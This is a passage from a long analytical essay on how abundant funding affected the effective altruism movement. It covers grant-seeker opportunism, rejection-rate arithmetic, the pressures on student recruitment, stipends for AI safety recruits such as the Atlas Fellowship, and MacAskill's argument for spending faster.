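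Habryka compared the movement to a start-up. In the early years, founders and employees spend long evenings together and come to trust each other. Once the product sells, the company hires quickly and uses up that trust, because nobody can be sure who believes in the work and who wants a share of the profits. He thought the movement had reached this second stage, particularly since FTX's announcements. He expected that at the following year's conferences, members would not be able to tell which newcomers shared a vision and which had come for the money.

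Habryka also predicted that within five years, a substantial fraction of the movement's leaders might each have someone whose full-time job was to get money, power or status out of them. This person would study the leader's preferences, draw flowcharts and plan what to say at parties. He said that such schemers surrounded almost every publicly visible billionaire, and that he knew some of the details in the case of the investor Peter Thiel. He gave academic research as a milder example. When he asked scientists in competitive fields how much of their lunchtime talk was about impressing grant and tenure committees, their answers ranged from 25% to 75%, with a median of about half.

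In the second comment, Habryka suggested that leaders might give in to temptation themselves, and that able outsiders would gradually notice that the leaders were no longer working for the common good. Donors might withdraw, since the movement's wealth and reputation were "ultimately borrowed" from a few people who would be watching how others used them. Members might also learn to manage the pressure, or split into factions. Habryka was not at all confident in these forecasts. He tentatively thought that growth on this scale was not worth the downsides, although the prospect of more ambitious work excited him. He had already noticed his own thinking shift from asking which plans were most likely to succeed to asking which could absorb the money.

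Patrick Gruban replied by questioning whether all this scheming was bad. If a global health charity spends months working out how to get onto GiveWell's list of top charities, it will have to collect evidence and improve its programmes. The effort is harmless when the funder measures the right thing. Yglesias suggested something similar under Kuhn's post, imagining members of Congress who backed a pandemic bill they cared nothing about to please EA donors. If the bill passes, the donors have what they wanted. Larks answered that this would be an ordinary purchase, and that it would become grift if a politician gave a speech to please the donors and then voted as he had always intended.

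A funder can ignore applicants' motives when it can check what its grants achieved. Gruban conceded that in longtermist work and community building there is often no evidence of results, so funders sometimes rely on whether they think the applicant shares their values. Those areas had the most new money, and applicants would gain the most there by pretending to share the funder's values.

Others doubted that opportunists would bother to apply. A commenter, MaxRa, expected that anyone able to write a brilliant false proposal could earn more in industry, and thought that altruists were fairly easy to recognise after a few long conversations. Another said that EA funders were more sceptical than almost any other source of money. Habryka replied that nearly all charitable grants require people to accept low salaries, and that effective altruism might be the only widely known community to pay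 high ones for projects that outsiders find hard to assess. MaxRa's point about earnings is convincing for an experienced engineer, but less so for a student or for a researcher whose alternative is a badly paid academic post.

Thomas Woodside, an undergraduate working on AI safety, suggested that funders look at what people had done before they knew about the money. Someone who had asked for donations in place of birthday presents as a child, or had become vegan alone at a young age, had not done so to get a grant. He thought that people should trust him a little but not a lot by this test, since he had first come to an EA event in 2019 partly because he wanted a job. The test becomes less useful each year as a larger share of newcomers hear of the money before they arrive, so he thought the movement would have to rely increasingly on proven accomplishments.

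Another commenter, Yitz, asked how much harm an untrustworthy grantee could do. Yitz argued that few people would disappear with the money, since they could do it only once, and that a grantee who lost interest would still produce something. Yitz added that when a movement struggles to spend its money, a little output may be better than none. Woodside answered that a bad project can do active harm by competing with a better one or meddling in policy.

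### What a high rejection rate shows

The most common reassurance was that funders rejected most applicants. MacAskill cited the Future Fund's open call, which had a rejection rate of over 95%. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022), published on 1 July, gave the final figures of 69 applications accepted, or 4%.

A rejection rate alone cannot answer the worry, because it doesn't show who the successful applicants were. Suppose a funder's checks pass 30% of sincere applicants and 10% of opportunists. These are good checks, since a sincere applicant is three times as likely to pass as an opportunist. The table shows what happens as more opportunists apply while the number of sincere applicants stays at 90.

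| Opportunists who apply | Grants to sincere applicants | Grants to opportunists | Applicants rejected | Opportunists' share of grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 1 | 72% | 4% |
| 90 | 27 | 9 | 80% | 25% |
| 270 | 27 | 27 | 85% | 50% |

The funder's checks are equally good in every row. As more opportunists apply, the funder rejects a larger share of applicants, but opportunists also receive a larger share of its grants. An influx of opportunists can therefore cause the rising rejection rate that people cite as evidence that there is no problem.

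The same reasoning applies to the Future Fund's 69 grants. Suppose its checks also made a sincere applicant three times as likely to get a grant as an opportunist. If one applicant in ten was an opportunist, two or three of the grants went to opportunists. If three in four were, about 35 did. The fund would have rejected 96% of applicants in both cases, so the rejection rate does not rule out the second, though nothing suggests that it is close to the truth.

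The example also supports CitizenTen's warning against simply becoming stricter. If the funder in the last row halves both pass rates, it makes 13 or 14 grants to each group, so half of its grants still go to opportunists and 13 or so sincere people lose funding. Telling the two groups apart more accurately does help. If the checks passed 30% of sincere applicants but only 3% of opportunists, the 270 opportunists would win eight grants, or 23% of the total. Goodhart's law has the opposite effect, because if opportunists learn to imitate sincere applicants perfectly, 30% of them pass as well, and they take 81 grants out of 108.

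Beckstead and colleagues partly explained the open call's 4% acceptance rate. First reviewers scored each application out of ten, and the 57% that scored below four had no real prospect of funding, so most rejections were easy. Another 20% scored at least six, and the fund accepted only 18% of those, so a skilled pretender would still have faced strong competition. However, applicants competed on the quality of their proposals, and someone who studies what funders like may write a very good one.

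Beckstead (2022), in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, wrote that two people had read every application to the open call, and that at least two more experts had reviewed most of the successful ones. Staff also looked for legal risks, bad publicity, interference with other grantmakers and harm to the community. These substantial checks contradict the idea that the fund gave money to anyone who asked. None of them deals specifically with whether applicants were sincere, though reviewers may well have formed a view.

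The open call also accounted for only about $26 million of the $132 million that the fund had given out by the end of June. Staff had found and made 25 grants worth $73 million, and regrantors had made 168 worth $31 million. The small grants to young people that CitizenTen had heard about resemble the regrantors' grants much more than the open call's, since regrantors made 110 of the fund's 119 grants below $50,000.

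The 95% figure gives no information about those grants. The fund approved regrantors' choices by default, after checking mainly for possible harm. An opportunist would have had to fool a regrantor, who might know the applicant personally, but would then have faced fewer obstacles than someone in the open call. Beckstead and colleagues thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. The remaining $6 million or so depended mainly on the regrantors' judgement.

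### Results, and people in between

Renewal gives a funder a second chance to tell opportunists from other grantees. MacAskill worried that easy money would let mediocre projects continue, but he expected that many first grants would not be renewed.

In the worst row of the table, 27 sincere grantees and 27 opportunists each have a grant. If the funder renews 80% of the sincere grantees and 20% of the opportunists a year later, it will renew about 22 and five respectively, so the opportunists' share falls from a half to a fifth. The funder has still paid for all 54 original grants. Renewal decisions also can't screen recipients of one-off awards, such as scholarships and summer stipends, and they work only where a year is long enough to produce results that a funder can judge. When one of Kuhn's readers asked for an example of an AI safety organisation that had found it harder to raise money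 after poor results, another could name only one public example and referred to others that were private.

The renewal example also treats people as either wholly sincere or wholly insincere, which several of Kuhn's readers thought unrealistic. Hardly anyone thinks of themselves as a grifter, and almost everyone is somewhat biased towards whatever will bring them money and influence. One reader worried less about outsiders with no interest in the movement than about the most self-promoting of ten sincere members gaining the most influence. Someone had joked to this reader, who cared about European Union policy, that a few weeks of mingling in Oxford would change more minds than the same time spent writing on the Forum. Another reader described how an honest person can gradually become less honest. A project fails, its founder finds that distorting the truth a little makes it still look successful,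 and after several such projects this becomes a habit.

If there are few pure opportunists, Kuhn's picture of one group driving out another is less plausible. His concern about information still applies, because a movement full of well-meaning people who each exaggerate slightly will also misjudge which projects are working. Better background checks would not help much with that, since these people would pass them honestly.

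The entrepreneur Trevor Klee had a similar argument with his readers that autumn, after he criticised projects competing for FTX money in a contest run by the website Clearer Thinking. Someone who helped run the contest's prediction market replied that a funder should try to do the most good in total, and that one with no bad-looking grants is being too cautious. Klee agreed that ambitious projects often fail, but thought a funder should be ashamed of backing projects that fail because the person in charge was dishonest.

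The same reader defended the applicants' sincerity by pointing out that two of them had spent time answering objections from strangers online. Klee replied that they had to, because good answers could help them win the money. He was right that their answers didn't show whether they were sincere, but this also left him with no evidence against them. Spencer Greenberg, who runs Clearer Thinking, objected that Klee had misdescribed several projects while implying that some of the applicants were grifters. Accusations based on impressions also harm sincere people.

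### The warning returns

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and for a time few people had reason to worry about too much money. The worry returned when employees of the AI company Anthropic, many of them familiar with effective altruism, seemed likely to be able to sell their shares. In December 2025, a Forum member called jenn quoted CitizenTen's warning at length in *The funding conversation we left unfinished*. In jenn's view, the movement had barely begun to consider what abundant money does to a community that runs on trust. Jenn also thought that the old habits had never gone away and that new money might "turbocharge" them.

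Some Forum readers thought jenn was worrying about the wrong people. One commenter was less concerned about a student who faked interest in the movement for a free trip than about organisations that avoided offending AI industry donors. Such organisations might, for example, stop arguing for a pause in AI development. This concern resembles Rosenfeld's more than CitizenTen's, because it is about how sincere people behave when they hope for a grant.

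On LessWrong, where jenn also published the post, a reader argued that opportunism is hard to avoid where money can do most, because the largest gains often come from neglected problems and untested people, which are also the hardest for funders to assess and so the easiest to exploit. The reader proposed that applicants show "proof of novel work", such as a detailed analysis or a small piece of useful work on the problem that nobody else was doing. This would make pretending harder, as frugality once did, but it would also favour applicants who could afford to work unpaid first. Another reader, who had followed the site since it began, offered himself as proof that it was possible to avoid being corrupted by money, saying he had never received any serious funding despite occasionally asking.

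In May 2026 a Forum post titled *Maybe this will sound impolite, but are we now in the vulture-feeding business?* repeated CitizenTen's warning. Its author had seen influential members sharing an article that forecast tens of billions of dollars in new giving, and asked whether it was wise to advertise the money publicly. A commenter called GV shared the alarm about the movement's culture but disliked the word "vultures", which seemed insulting to people who were sensibly looking for funding. GV thought that many projects could do well under leaders who had not spent much time on the movement's ideas, and recommended investing heavily in grantmaking so that scrutiny kept pace with the money. The author largely agreed, and said that even people who treated the work as "just another job" might be fine, but feared that a "37–100 billion dollar billboard" would attract scammers.

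The Future Fund's open call gives some idea of what widely advertised funding attracts. The fund promoted the call heavily on Twitter, with an easy form and a long list of project ideas, hoping that company founders from outside the movement would apply. Beckstead and colleagues reported that few did, and that the call took much more staff time per dollar granted than regranting. It did turn up some good projects they would otherwise have missed. Most of the proposals that the publicity brought in were ones the fund did not want, but sincere people can also write poor proposals, and the fund published nothing about how many applicants were insincere.

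## The worry about paid recruitment of students, including into AI safety

Unlike the Future Fund's open call, which relied on people to apply, student groups actively recruited, and by 2022 funders were paying many of the organisers who did this. In *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (2022), Theo Hawking argued that this recruitment was driving away some of the people the movement most needed. Rosenfeld had worried about students who stayed for the benefits, while Hawking was writing about those who left early or never joined.

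### The people who stayed away

Hawking's evidence was personal experience and that of four friends. The first friend went to an introductory talk and later took up one of the careers that 80,000 Hours rates highest for direct impact. She liked the ideas and often asked herself what an effective altruist would do, but she didn't join because she had the impression that nobody could be only partly involved. The second took an introductory fellowship, a course of group discussions, where the organisers invited criticism in the first session. When he offered some, they thanked him, gave no satisfying answer, and built the rest of the course on the claims he doubted.

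The third, a statistician with an offer from a trading firm, wanted to give some of his income to charity but not to the movement's causes, and readily called the movement a cult. The fourth had just started work in one of those causes and lived in a city with many members, but had never heard of an event there. Hawking had read about effective altruism for years before university, but thought the local group's offer of a walk and career advice with a committee member was too much like a student religious society. Older members who never tried to persuade anyone later changed Hawking's mind.

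Hawking also objected to particular practices. Some organisers introduced the movement by reading out a script, and some kept notes on their conversations with students, without asking, in the kind of database companies use to track customers. One organiser admitted that if a series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play those moves. People who had known about effective altruism for less than a year were running groups with significant resources and instructions to grow.

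Jamie Bernardi, who had helped to build the movement in Cambridge since 2015, reported that volunteers at that year's freshers' fair overheard about ten groups of three people agreeing that effective altruism was a cult. The volunteers were at an affiliated table just beyond the effective altruism one. Bernardi estimated that these groups made up 1–2% of the two or three thousand people who passed, but the true share could be much higher, since the volunteers can't have heard most conversations. Acquaintances told Bernardi that the free books, all by long-standing members of the movement, felt like doctrine. A former organiser in London remembered someone comparing them to free Bibles, and a member in Boston said the group there lent books out instead.

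Another reader was reluctant to learn much from "a few sarcastic teenagers", and wanted to hear from capable people who had thought hard about the movement and then declined to join. That is a reasonable standard, and Hawking's first two friends come close to meeting it. Five people from one circle can show that the problem exists, but they are little evidence of how common it is. Hawking would reply that organisers hardly ever learn why someone left. A student who finds a group too zealous has no reason to tell it so, and one who hears from a friend that it is a cult never attends, so organisers cannot ask them why.

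### Counting highly engaged EAs

Community builders called people deeply committed to the movement "highly engaged EAs", or HEAs, and often counted them to see how well a group was doing. Hawking explained that they did this because it is easy to tell whether someone is highly engaged, and much harder to tell whether a civil servant who once took the course now makes slightly better decisions.

Hawking applied Goodhart's law to recruiters, as CitizenTen had to people seeking grants. The movement's strategists had pictured a larger community that also reasoned and worked together well, and having more highly engaged EAs was a sign of that. By the time the strategy reached a second-year university student, it had become an instruction to make other people enthusiastic and count them at the end of the year.

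Hawking imagined two students in their first session. Alice has met communists, cryptocurrency enthusiasts and others with a complete view of what matters, and she expects to lose arguments to people who repeat what professors have argued, so she suspends judgement. She disputes some of the assumptions, is thanked but not answered, and leaves unimpressed. Bob feels aimless and would like someone to tell him what to do. He finds the arguments persuasive and wants them to be right, but has no idea how he would find out if they were wrong. In this example, an organiser who needs more highly engaged effective altruists will talk to Bob rather than Alice.

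Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it takes four hours of conversation to turn a Bob into an HEA and twenty to do the same for an Alice. An organiser with 40 hours a term can then produce ten Bobs or two Alices. Recruiting Bobs produces five times as many HEAs, but it is better for the movement only if an Alice is worth less than five Bobs.

Hawking thought she might well be worth more. The movement already had far more applicants than jobs. When its leaders listed the skills they lacked, government and policy expertise came first, followed by management, the ability to work out what matters most, entrepreneurship, and social skills. Technical expertise in AI came sixth. People who are good at working out what matters are likely to pick holes in an argument when they first hear it. If every group filters slightly against such people, the losses add up across the movement.

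Growth makes this worse. Hawking supposed a method that yields ten HEAs a year, two of whom go on to use the same method. If each organiser works for one year, the method recruits 10 people in the first year, 20 in the second and 40 in the third. After ten years it has recruited 10,230 people, half of them in the last year. That is more than the 7,500 members Todd had estimated for the whole movement in 2021. Most members would then be new, recruited by a method that had become dominant because it was quick to copy.

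AI safety was a partial exception. Hawking accepted that one person actually working on it is worth more than a hundred machine learning researchers who think it sounds important, so counting committed people made more sense there. But Hawking also thought that a few exceptional researchers do most of the valuable work in AI safety and that all of them reason unusually well. If so, a group that gives up careful reasoning to recruit more researchers may gain average ones and lose the best. Hawking gave no evidence for this claim.

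Most of the advice that followed would cost little. Organisers should avoid anything that many people would find creepy if they knew about it, and should ask friends outside the movement before trying something new. They could offer pizza to people who had dropped out of the course in return for explaining why. Senior members should coach and monitor organisers who produced many HEAs, as well as praise them. Hawking saw nothing wrong with free pizza at a discussion group, but warned against offering people respect and friendship on condition that they say AI safety matters, because some would then say it for that reason.

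### The reply from the Global Challenges Project

The most detailed reply came from James, who worked for the Global Challenges Project, which ran workshops for students. He agreed with all of Hawking's advice and thought many student leaders agreed with its general direction. These leaders found the advice hard to follow because they had degrees to finish, could give their groups only a few hours a week, and were struggling to keep up.

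James accepted that groups concentrated on whoever agreed first, but thought they did so because it was easier, not because they were counting HEAs. A tired organiser with an hour to spare will talk to Bob whether or not anyone is counting. James said it would be "super bad" if funders were pressing groups for numbers, but he had not got that impression from the leaders he talked to. He said CEA defined the metric vaguely, and most groups were small, somewhat chaotic and "not very good at optimising for anything in particular". He asked for anecdotes to the contrary. If he was right, groups needed more money and staff, so that someone had time for Alice.

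James agreed that the movement could seem like a cult. He blamed its emphasis on outreach and how seriously members took the ideas, a seriousness that had also drawn him in. When he was new, he had argued fervently and badly because the conclusions seemed obvious to him and he could not see why others didn't accept them. He advised organisers that it was not their job to make anyone an effective altruist, and that hurrying leads to careless reasoning or, at worst, deceit. He disliked the business jargon around databases but thought there were good and bad ways to use them. He suggested more groups devoted to a single cause or to giving, to make joining less all-or-nothing for people like Hawking's first and fourth friends, who had no comfortable way to take part. He listed Hawking's complaint about inexperienced organisers but did not answer it.

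The two agreed on what was happening to Alice but disagreed about the cause, and the two causes call for conflicting remedies. Suppose the organiser in the example gets funding and now has 100 hours. If there are only ten Bobs in the course, the first 40 hours go to them and the other 60 produce three Alices, so the extra money helps, as James hoped. But an organiser who is trying to raise the count can spend those 60 hours finding fifteen more Bobs elsewhere on campus, and then the extra money speeds up the damage.

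Ivy Mazzola noted that CEA's accelerator for new groups required only one organiser to have spent 25 hours on the movement's ideas, and doubted that this was enough to answer objections without repeating stock phrases. A CEA staff member replied that 25 hours was a minimum, that the programme screened organisers in other ways, and that some excellent ones had come straight from an introductory course. Another commenter said that the HEA label measures commitment but not ability, and guessed that people preferred it because anyone can become committed but few can become brilliant. This commenter had recently talked to organisers at several leading American universities and found that they cared more about good research, jobs and new projects than about engagement. The commenter acknowledged that the organisers may have known which answer was wanted.

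A former Yale organiser wrote that discussions of more than a hundred candidates for jobs and grants had usually focused on how the person thought, with commitment to the movement an afterthought. A reader replied that, from what they had seen, this was less true for community-building jobs. If both are right, the people choosing new recruits would have faced a weaker test of judgement than the researchers and grantmakers those recruits hoped to become, which fits Hawking's problem fairly well.

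One commenter doubted that better manners would solve much. In the commenter's view, people who recoil from free books and career advice infer that a group investing so heavily in them wants a lot in return, and they are "basically correct about that". If so, some of their suspicion accurately reflects how much effective altruism asks of its most committed members, and spending more on recruits will tend to make them more suspicious.

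### What money bought in AI safety

The funding overhang gave AI safety the strongest reason to pay for recruitment, and some of the spending was on courses. *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* (Woodside, 2022) announced a fully remote, nine-week summer programme to teach undergraduates machine learning so that they could go on to safety research. Each student who finished received $4,500, which the organisers compared to the pay for an undergraduate research post. Sixty-three students graduated, so the stipends came to about $284,000 if all of them took the money. The organisers called the programme intense and time-consuming, and judged that many students had noticeably sped up their careers in AI safety. They planned follow-up surveys to see whether the effect lasted.

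Other grants went to individuals. According to *Marius Hobbhahn*, a page by the funder ARM Fund, Hobbhahn received $30,103 in July 2022 to do nine months of independent safety research alongside a doctorate in Tübingen, and later founded Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. According to ARM Fund's *Caleb Withers*, Withers received $15,000 in April 2022 to explore careers in reducing AI risk, and later worked on AI safety as a research assistant at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

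These are good results for the money, but they are also the cases a funder would choose to publish, and neither man was a beginner. Hobbhahn had already written safety research that impressed the fund, and Withers had advised the New Zealand government and finished a master's degree in security studies. Their success supports paying people with a track record to change direction, but it provides little evidence on whether to pay first-year students to become interested.

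The boldest spending was on even younger people. *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* offered $50,000 scholarships to anyone in the world who was in high school or aged 14 to 19. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million for the fellowship through CEA to help such students "pursue highly impactful careers", and classed the grant as part of its effort to increase the number of people working on global catastrophic risks. The 100 or so scholarships would have used the whole grant. According to the EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* entry, the Future Fund contributed another $5 million.

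| Payment in 2022 | Recipient | Amount per person |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning course, nine weeks | Undergraduate who finished | $4,500 |
| Career exploration grant | Former policy adviser | $15,000 |
| Independent research, nine months | Doctoral student with published work | $30,103 |
| Atlas scholarship, plus summer programme | High-school student | $50,000 |

The largest payment went to the people with the shortest track records, and the programme that required nine weeks of hard work paid the least. One argument for this is that a talented 16-year-old's whole career can still be influenced, and a large prize attracts applicants who would ignore a small one. But a funder has much less evidence for judging a 16-year-old than for judging a doctoral student with papers, so the largest awards were also the ones where it was hardest to rule out CitizenTen's fear that applicants had learned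 what to say.

Open Philanthropy kept supporting Atlas, on a smaller scale. It added $1.8 million after the first grant, probably in December 2022. *Atlas Fellowship* (2023), a page from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds Open Philanthropy's grants, lists another $2 million in April 2023. The four grants total $13.8 million. A copy of the Atlas Fellowship website describes later terms of a $10,000 scholarship and a free 11-day course for up to 100 students, which would have cut scholarship spending from $5 million to $1 million. In November 2023 the organisers announced they were winding down the programme.

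By then the first fellows had been out of the programme for little more than a year, and many were still in school or had just started university, so it was too early to know whether it had changed their careers. The later grants show that Open Philanthropy's staff still thought Atlas worth supporting after its first summer, but the grant pages describe what the money was for and don't report results. The organisers cut the scholarship by four-fifths, which suggests that they either no longer thought they needed to offer $50,000 to attract the students they wanted, or could no longer afford to after the Future Fund closed.

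### Why AI safety appealed to undergraduates

A year after Hawking's post, Banerjee (2023) described the same process from his experience as an organiser. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, he explained why he had resigned as president of Columbia University's group and left the movement. Three months after he first got involved, he flew to a conference in San Francisco and then went to a retreat for longtermist organisers. He had served for about a year when he resigned, which puts the trip in about the middle of 2022.

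At the retreat, almost everyone he met told him that AI safety was the most important cause. He knew too little to argue, and there was no time between conversations to read opposing arguments. He went home a longtermist who put AI safety first. Several months later, after rereading criticisms that included Hawking's, he decided that he had been "duped". He also noticed that people in the movement had not asked for his reasons until he stopped agreeing with them, and then asked for many.

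Banerjee thought introductory courses worked in a similar way. At Columbia, the early weeks covered effective charities and animals, and the later weeks covered extinction, longtermism and AI. Students who cared about the early topics but rejected the later ones concluded that the movement had no place for them, while those who accepted the later ones stayed and taught the next course. If this happened every term, it could fill a group with people who worried about AI even if nobody had changed their mind. He suspected that he was overestimating the influence of teachers, and that most highly engaged members had held similar views before they arrived.

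In the last week of one course he asked five students to name the most pressing problem. Two said global health, one said climate change and two said AI safety, though neither of those two had any background in AI. He then spent his time steering them towards conferences, workshops and further courses, and didn't follow up with the other three. He came to think this was a mistake, because a student who has just adopted an unusual view most needs help testing it.

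Readers of *University EA Groups Need Fixing* found this example weak, and two out of five is not much of a consensus. One asked whether people also needed a background in climate science before they could put climate change first, and others said that introductory material on AI safety required little technical knowledge. One suggested that a better test was whether students could explain their reasons in their own words. These objections discredit the example, but they don't affect his account of the retreat, where he was the one converted and, by his own description, could not have explained his reasons that way.

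One commenter, who had helped to restart a university group and later left it, reported that members who favoured AI safety found it easier to get recognition and funding. The commenter was "quite certain" of being able to get money from CEA by lying about sharing that priority, but hadn't tried, so the comment doesn't establish how funders would have responded. The belief could still do harm, since an organiser who thinks money depends on an opinion has a reason to claim to hold it.

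A reader pointed out a simpler explanation for some of the tilt towards AI. Donors can hire outsiders for global health work more easily than for work on catastrophic risk, so a funder might spend its recruitment money mainly on longtermist causes without wanting to influence anyone's opinions. Another reader replied that the movement would then fill with people worried about catastrophe because it had sought them out, and its members might mistake the number of worried people for evidence that the worry was correct.

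Banerjee called his own pay "outrageous", without giving the figure. He doubted that it had achieved much, since it had not made him take the job more seriously, and he thought most organisers came from wealthy families. He proposed paying only those in need, or cutting the rate to something like $15 an hour. Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's work with university groups, replied that Open Philanthropy paid for most organisers' time and CEA gave only some stipends. Organisers now had to ask for a stipend instead of getting one by default, CEA held part of it back until they had done the work, and it was considering ending stipends. Her own pay as a student organiser had replaced part-time jobs, and she had turned it down in a term when she didn't need it. Both experiences are believable and point towards paying according to need, though McCurdy warned that need is hard to check.

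McCurdy also said that CEA most often refused to support a group because its organisers agreed with the ideas without understanding them. CEA told them to learn the main arguments and objections, then apply again. If CEA applied that check consistently, it partly addressed Hawking's complaint, because it would stop someone like Bob from running a group before he could answer someone like Alice. It would not change what happened to people like Alice in existing groups.

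MacAskill also replied to Banerjee. He had felt social pressure towards particular beliefs himself, and thought it was much easier for a group to count new AI safety researchers than people who had reached their own considered conclusions. His best guess was that AI safety should have a separate movement, so that effective altruism could go back to asking an open question. A student could then join an AI safety group knowing what it was for. Another reader feared that separation would leave each side with fewer people to disagree with.

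### Career changes as a target

In 2022 James had asked for evidence that funders pressed groups for numbers. *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (hbesceli, 2026) later provided some. Hbesceli managed CEA's Community Building Grants between 2018 and 2021, and decided whether to renew a grant mainly by looking at cases in which a group member had gone on to a potentially high-impact job. Hbesceli now considers this a mistake, because organisers often gave career advice one to one while their own funding depended on which careers people chose. Hbesceli argues that nobody would trust a university careers adviser who worked on those terms.

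The admission partly answers James's question. At least one funder had judged groups by a countable result, though it counted jobs rather than HEAs, and hbesceli couldn't say how much this had changed what organisers did. The programme hbesceli described predates Hawking's post, so James may still have been right about the student groups he knew in 2022.

Hbesceli's broader criticism was of CEA's current strategy, which treats growth as the cornerstone of the movement's recovery from FTX. Hbesceli argued that a community designed as a funnel, with newcomers at the top and approved careers at the bottom, has already settled on its answers and so cannot honestly ask how to do the most good. On this view, people who share the movement's principles but doubt its conclusions drift away, and faster growth speeds up their departure. People already at the bottom of the funnel also have little reason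 to stay involved, which hbesceli thought helps explain why so many experienced members avoid the effective altruist label.

Tristan Katz, who helps newcomers in Switzerland, disagreed strongly. Katz argued that effective altruism had always meant acting on answers as well as looking for them, and that a science teacher can explain how greenhouse gases warm the planet, and encourage students to become climate scientists, without discouraging questions. Another commenter asked whether members should be as confident in their conclusions as a biology teacher is about cells. Katz settled on economics as a closer comparison, but a different commenter objected that economists vigorously dispute the case for AI catastrophe. The analogy works for telling students that some charities achieve far more than others, but it is weaker for AI risk, the field where recruiters had the most money.

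McCurdy, by then in charge of growth at CEA, replied on 8 June 2026 that a question helps no one if nobody acts on it, and that CEA used metrics to see whether people were acting. She accepted that every metric can distort behaviour, and asked for evidence of places where CEA's work was harming the community. Her own earlier defence of groups shows how hard it is to provide that evidence. In her 2024 talk *Rekindling the Fire*, she reported that people surveyed about what had influenced them mentioned university groups more often than any other kind of community building. This counts in the groups' favour, but a survey of people who became involved will always find the Bobs and Alices who stayed, and would have missed Hawking's friends.

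James Herbert replied to hbesceli with another survey, in which members' overall satisfaction was stable in 2024, though people who had joined earlier were less satisfied than newer members. A reader replied that CEA's growth strategy came perhaps six to twelve months after its chief executive joined in February 2024, so its effects would probably show up only in later data.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought hbesceli had overlooked Anthropic. He found it plausible that the rest of the movement would end up mainly as a recruiting pipeline for the company, and saw this as another reason not to judge student groups by where their members found jobs. The commenter Denkenberger replied that jobs at Anthropic were a tiny percentage of those 80,000 Hours recommends. But Ngo's point was about which jobs recruits would take, which the share of recommended jobs doesn't show.

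## The case for spending faster

Rosenfeld and CitizenTen had described ways money could harm the movement, and Kuhn and Hawking soon described more. MacAskill accepted that such harm was possible, but he thought the movement was more likely to fail by having billions of dollars and doing too little with them. He distinguished errors of commission, meaning harm done by acting badly, from errors of omission, meaning good lost by failing to act. A funder makes the first kind of error if it pays for a project that damages its own field, and the second if it never pays for the masks that would have stopped a pandemic. He wanted members to guard against both, an attitude he called "judicious ambition". 80,000 Hours republished MacAskill's essay because it found the perspective particularly useful.

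### Errors that nobody sees

MacAskill argued that people often criticise an organisation for being ineffective but hardly ever criticise someone for not founding one that should have existed. He gave the example of his 2012 talk on earning to give at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Bankman-Fried attended, and asked whether anyone would have berated him for not giving it. People who dislike criticism will therefore tend to attempt too little, even if they care a great deal about results.

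Charity pay makes it even harder to persuade founders to take large risks. Venture capitalists struggle with this too, and their solution is to let successful founders become very rich. Someone who founds a charity more valuable to the world than Uber will earn much less than Uber's founders did, even if charity salaries rise enormously. They risk failing in public without the prospect of a fortune, although MacAskill noted that the good they do is some compensation.

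He also wanted to make the loss easier to feel. In global health it is already plain, because people die every year of diseases that donors could have paid to prevent. For risks to humanity's survival, he suggested imagining oneself in a disaster film, with an asteroid visibly on its way. Anyone in that position would worry about doing the wrong thing, but more about not doing enough. The comparison works best when everyone can see the asteroid and knows roughly how to deflect it. Members in 2022 disagreed about how dangerous AI was and which research would make it safer, and funding a misguided project sooner doesn't help.

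In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded that April, MacAskill argued more generally for ambition because he thought a few projects do far more good than all the others. Suppose 99 projects out of 100 do one unit of good and the last does 1,000. The typical project does one unit but the average is eleven, so anyone who aims for a typical result gives up most of the good they could expect to do. Bankman-Fried had put FTX's chance of success at only 20%, but MacAskill pointed out that a fifth of Bankman-Fried's eventual fortune was still more than he could have made by staying at the trading firm Jane Street.

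These arguments explain why people would overlook errors of omission and why some could be very large. They do not show that omission was the bigger danger in 2022, because an error that is easy to overlook may also be small. MacAskill relied on a series of calculations to estimate the size of that danger.

### Two billion dollars a year

MacAskill first calculated how much the donors would have to give away each year to stop their wealth from growing. He assumed a return of 5% a year after inflation and got about $2 billion, which implies assets of $40 billion. If donors gave only $1 billion a year, after a decade they would have given away $10 billion and still hold about $53 billion, more than they started with.

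Most of the difficulty came from FTX's money, because Bankman-Fried favoured causes with few organisations able to take large grants. His co-founder, Gary Wang, was worth an estimated $5.9 billion and planned to give most of it away. Their combined $29.9 billion would return about $1.5 billion a year. MacAskill guessed that the Future Fund might grant $300 million in 2022, a very fast start for a new funder but still $1.2 billion less than the annual return.

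MacAskill used the Gates Foundation as a warning. In 2022 it was giving away about $6 billion a year, more than any other foundation, and its founders wanted it to spend everything within 20 years of their deaths. But by his count the wealth behind it had grown from $100 billion in 2000 to $316 billion. At a 5% return, that wealth would earn nearly $16 billion a year, more than twice what the foundation was giving away. If the founders lived another 30 years, it would have to give more than $17 billion every year to finish on time. In 2025 Gates set an earlier deadline, announcing that the foundation would spend its money and close by the end of 2045.

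His $316 billion includes $120 billion belonging to the investor Warren Buffett, who had pledged to give almost all of it away. Even without Buffett's money, the foundation was giving away only about three-fifths of the return. So a funder that tries hard to spend can still give away less than its investments earn. Whether faster giving would have done more good depends on what the extra money would have bought. MacAskill declined to name the best rate in the essay, but in the interview he said that Gates probably ought to have given more, because the best opportunities disappear as poor countries develop.

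The $2 billion figure depended heavily on FTX, which accounted for about three-quarters of the $40 billion. A commenter, Keith Wynroe, pointed out that FTX's valuation apparently dated from a fundraising round in January. Since then, shares in Coinbase, the most similar publicly traded exchange, had fallen by about 62%. Wynroe did not think the point was very important, but it changes the result a good deal. MacAskill had said that grants of $300 million would be about 30% of the movement's giving that year, which implied a total of about $1 billion.

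| Value of the two FTX fortunes | All assets | Return at 5% | Expected giving in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $29.9 billion, as published | $40 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| $11.4 billion, after a 62% fall | $21.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $1 billion |
| Nothing | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.7 billion, without the Future Fund |

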